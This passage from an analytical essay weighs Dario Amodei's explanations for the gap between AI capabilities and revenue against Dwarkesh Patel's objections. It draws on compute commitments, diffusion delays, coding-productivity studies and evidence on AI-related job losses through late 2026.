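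He also denied that the industry as a whole was building too little. He estimated that it would add 10–15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and that this would roughly triple each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. At least on his estimates, the industry's plans match a forecast of trillions in revenue.

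Anthropic's contracts support much of what Amodei said about the risk. Dina reports from the draft prospectus that Anthropic had $518 billion in planned infrastructure spending, about 80% of which it either could not cancel or had to pay for even if it didn't use the capacity. Its agreements with xAI, for up to $84.5 billion of capacity, provide some protection because they are easier to leave.

Anthropic ended up buying too little compute. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded its expectations and it took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter for hardware bought at a premium. The expensive compute helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. This was a tolerable mistake for a company with $17 billion in quarterly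 revenue, but buying too much by the same proportion might not have been. Amodei had told Patel that he accepted the risk of having more demand than he could serve.

The company has since ordered far more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. In a simplified model that Amodei gave Patel, $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue, with half the compute serving customers and half training new models. By that ratio, $70.7 billion supports about $106 billion of revenue. On the tenfold curve, Anthropic would take in about $220 billion over the same twelve months. The ratio is only a rough guide, and Anthropic can still buy more compute at short notice, but it has evidently not planned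 for another tenfold year.

Amodei's defence of his compute purchases therefore succeeds, though it weakens the argument from growth. He is right that a company can expect enormous revenue and still refuse to bet its survival on when that revenue will arrive. But he told Patel in February that Anthropic's compute would not "capture the full 10x a year", and the company's later orders are similarly cautious. Outsiders who use tenfold annual growth to predict when the revenue gap will close should discount it at least as heavily as he does.

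## Amodei's second answer: firms take time to adopt AI

Amodei's second answer to the revenue-gap argument is that even an excellent product takes time to spread. In February 2026 he told Patel that the models' abilities are growing exponentially, and that their diffusion through the economy is a second exponential that follows later. Both are fast, but firms are always catching up with the models, so revenue at any moment reflects less than the models can do.

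Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". He rejects the view that AI will spread so slowly that progress hardly matters. He also rejects the view that AI will improve itself and transform the world almost at once, which he caricatured as Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture a star's energy) within nanoseconds.

### From start-up to large company

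His example is Claude Code, which a developer can install and start using straight away. Individual enthusiasts and young start-ups take up each new feature many months before, say, a large company that sells food. At the large company, several things have to happen first:

1. Lawyers review the purchase, and security and compliance staff approve it.
2. The company's leaders, who are further from AI than a start-up's founders, learn what the tool is and decide whether it is worth $50 million.
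3. They explain the decision to people two levels below them.
4. The company plans a rollout to 3,000 developers and gives each of them access.

Someone then has to change security permissions, or rewrite an old program that checks code before release. Amodei said that Claude can do the rewriting, but that somebody has to tell it to. He added that many large companies were taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing procedures because they found the tool so productive.

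The example separates adoption from the model's ability fairly well, since the start-up and the food company can buy the same model on the same day. A large company's old code may still be harder for the model to work with. But the delay in the example lasts only months.

Amodei thinks trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after the country of geniuses arrives. He allows that it could take five, though he is sceptical of that. He compares the problem to curing diseases. Even if an AI invented every cure, companies would still have to manufacture the drugs and regulators would have to approve them. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine. Amodei expects most uses of AI to spread more easily than vaccines.

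### Patel: diffusion is "cope"

Patel calls this kind of explanation "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He thinks people use it to avoid admitting that the models lack the abilities most work requires.

Patel bases this on a comparison with hiring in his December 2025 essay. He argues that an able AI could read a firm's messages and shared drive in minutes and immediately absorb the skills of the firm's other AI workers. He also likens hiring to what economists call a lemons market (after bad used cars), where buyers can't tell good from bad. A firm that starts another copy of a vetted model avoids the risk of a bad hire.

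Patel also quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that however skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, AGI will be able to do it too.

Immigrants are a weaker example than Byrnes suggests. Foreign doctors often wait years for a licence. Immigrants who start quickly join firms that already have contracts, payrolls and levels of access designed for people, whereas a firm taking on its first AI workers has to work out equivalents for them. Taking on AI workers is also riskier than Patel allows, because every copy of a model has the same faults. But most of these difficulties come with the first copy, so the thousandth AI worker should be much easier to take on than the thousandth employee, as Patel says.

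Amodei answered that adoption does take time, and not only because of the models' limitations. He said that even a country of geniuses would not be "an infinitely compelling product". Patel accepted that adoption might cause a slight slowdown, but he objected to people who say that the models would already amount to AGI if firms adopted them.

Amodei thinks everyone would know if the country of geniuses existed, so he is not one of those people. He therefore concedes much of Patel's conclusion about the models of 2025. But Patel expects much better models to spread through firms very quickly once they exist, while Amodei would not count on trillions of dollars in revenue in the first year.

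Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, expects delay for a different reason. He thinks much of what makes a firm work is unwritten. If so, an AI can't learn a job by reading the firm's files. In his June 2025 essay, Patel answered critics of this kind. He argued that the largest companies haven't transformed their work with AI because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers are stodgy.

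Mollick's point supports both sides. It weakens Patel's claim that an AI could settle into a firm within minutes. But human newcomers learn the firm's unwritten rules by working there, not by reading the shared drive, and Patel says the models can't learn this way.

### How much of the gap is delay?

A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose that every customer buys what the latest models are worth to it, but *L* years late. If revenue multiplies by *g* each year, immediate adoption would multiply it by

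*g* to the power *L*.

If revenue grows tenfold a year, a six-month delay in adoption makes it about 3 times smaller than it would otherwise be, and a one-year delay makes it 10 times smaller. Anthropic's revenue at the start of 2026 was about 3,000 times smaller than an illustrative $30 trillion in wages. Accounting for a one-year delay would reduce that gap to a factor of 300, and missing abilities would have to explain most of the rest. For delay to explain the whole gap, customers would have to be three and a half years late, which is longer than Anthropic had been earning revenue.

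This model could understate the effect of delay, because some firms may not have started adopting AI. But tests that don't depend on adoption also suggest that AI lacks some abilities. When Epoch AI gave AI models its own staff's work in November 2026, Hong found that none met the standard for employees.

### Coding as the test case

Slow adoption should matter least in coding, because developers can install the tools themselves and models are better at coding than at most office work. Patel therefore asked Amodei where the "renaissance of software" was. People said they were starting many projects with Claude Code, but Patel did not see a large increase in new features.

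Software output has since risen somewhat. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who compared developers with and without AI tools. The tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

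Patel also cited a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers felt more productive with AI, but took 19% longer. (Patel described the result as a 20% fall in the amount of code merged, but METR measured time.)

METR (2026) updated that work with results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones.

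| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the experiment alone doesn't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks the real saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

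Amodei told Patel that the gains inside Anthropic were "really unambiguous", because a company under such commercial pressure has no time to fool itself. His confidence is weak evidence, since the developers in METR's trial also believed that AI was helping them. His estimate of a 15–20% overall speed-up is more useful and is close to METR's result for the returning developers. He said the speed-up had been about 5% six months earlier, too small to give any lab a lasting lead, and that he expected it to keep growing.

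AI assistance seems to have sped up Anthropic's research. METR examined that research between August and October 2026, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

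Ordinary companies have gained less from their coding tools. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted late or not at all. Adoption dates varied because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others. Coding agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, raised the number of lines of code by 30%. But they found no statistically significant rise in finished work, and ruled out an increase of more than 12%. The extra code piled up in review, where colleagues check changes before release. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision.

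O'Reilly reports a similar pattern at CircleCI, which automatically tests and builds customers' code. Activity on its service rose 59%, but the median team added 7% less to its main branch, the shared version of the code.

Better models may not relieve this bottleneck by themselves. A US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks in June 2026, and most of its users in Claude Code went back to the older Opus 4.8. According to Pipeline Mag's AI-generated article *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), Yining Hua of Harvard found that they merged work at almost the same rate as before. Yet a stronger model can make a large difference on a self-contained task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to speed up a model-training script. Those using Fable 5 achieved in 4.4 hours of active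 work what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

Amodei's account of lawyers and budgets can't explain the results at firms that had already adopted the tools. Either these firms haven't yet reorganised their work around AI, which is a later stage of diffusion, or the code still isn't reliable enough to release without human review, which is a limit on what the AI can do. The increase in revisions suggests that reliability is at least part of the problem. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, so they can't show whether models released since then are more reliable.

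These results also complicate the revenue-gap argument. Coding tools brought in billions of dollars while the average adopter's finished output rose by at most 12%. So firms sometimes pay for AI before they get much out of it, and revenue can lead the value the models deliver as well as lag it.

### Amodei's job forecasts

If AI takes over office work, the effect should eventually appear in employment as well as revenue. In his best-known forecast, published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He called an economy with 10% growth and 20% of people out of work one possible scenario.

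The article also reports that Amodei and others feared this would happen "almost overnight", as business leaders noticed the savings and replaced workers en masse. That fits poorly with what he told Patel nine months later about legal reviews and rollouts.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". Fortune (2026) reports that he repeated the forecast for entry-level jobs in the essay and at Davos that month. If the five years restarted then, they would end in January 2031.

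In February Amodei told Patel that people had misunderstood his forecasts about programmers. He had predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He said this had happened at Anthropic and many of its customers, but that it didn't mean companies needed 90% fewer programmers. Even if AI did all of today's programming tasks, people could move on to higher-level work. He still expected demand for software engineers to fall by 90%, but gave no date.

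Amodei sounded more optimistic in May, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. He said that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive. He cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. He also warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause great disruption.

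In June, Amodei wrote that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Anthropic published scenarios for US jobs in September, and the headline of Jassem's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) gives a four-year timeframe for that loss. On 25 November, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) repeated Amodei's five-year warning, though it may have drawn on older remarks.

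### What has happened to jobs

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Hiring had stalled, but nothing like Amodei's scenario had occurred in the first year and a half.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month. The US labour force is about 170 million, so unemployment of 10% would mean roughly 10 million more people out of work than in November. To reach that level by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 240,000 a month. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because many people who lose a job soon find another. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and a count of layoffs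 misses the jobs that firms never advertise.

Call centres are a more direct test, because chatbots already do some of their work. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots, which suggests that chatbots contributed to it but doesn't prove it. The decline is also small for an occupation that AI should affect early.

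The evidence on young workers is more worrying. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied US payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since generative AI became widespread, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held up. The Miami Herald cites a SignalFire report that large technology companies' hiring of new graduates is nearly 50% below its pre-pandemic level. This is weaker evidence, because the comparison starts before ChatGPT's release and so includes the effects of the pandemic and higher interest rates.

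Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, is less worried. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that McCrory found unemployment has not risen more among workers whose tasks Claude often automates than among others. In July McCrory predicted that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year. His finding is compatible with the Stanford result because US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one doesn't count as an unemployed programmer or analyst.

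McCrory's explanation is closer to Patel's than to Amodei's. He says that AI's abilities remain "stubbornly jagged", that there is no occupation in which Claude handles every task, and that complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes.

None of this refutes Amodei's forecast, which has more than three years to run. If job losses come suddenly once models pass some threshold, as the May 2025 account suggests, we would expect unemployment to be low in 2026. But his view that firms take time to adopt AI makes the forecast harder to meet. In February 2026 he gave about even odds that the "country of geniuses" would arrive within one to three years. If it arrives in early 2029 and firms need another one or two years to adopt it, much of the job loss would come after May 2030. Less capable models may be enough for entry-level jobs, so those could go sooner, but firms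 would still need time to replace the workers.

The national unemployment rate will be a poor test even in 2030, because a recession alone could push it to 10%. Comparing exposed and less exposed workers of the same age is more informative and could show an effect well before then. If AI is on course to eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, the 13% gap that the Stanford researchers found should widen greatly by 2028 or 2029.
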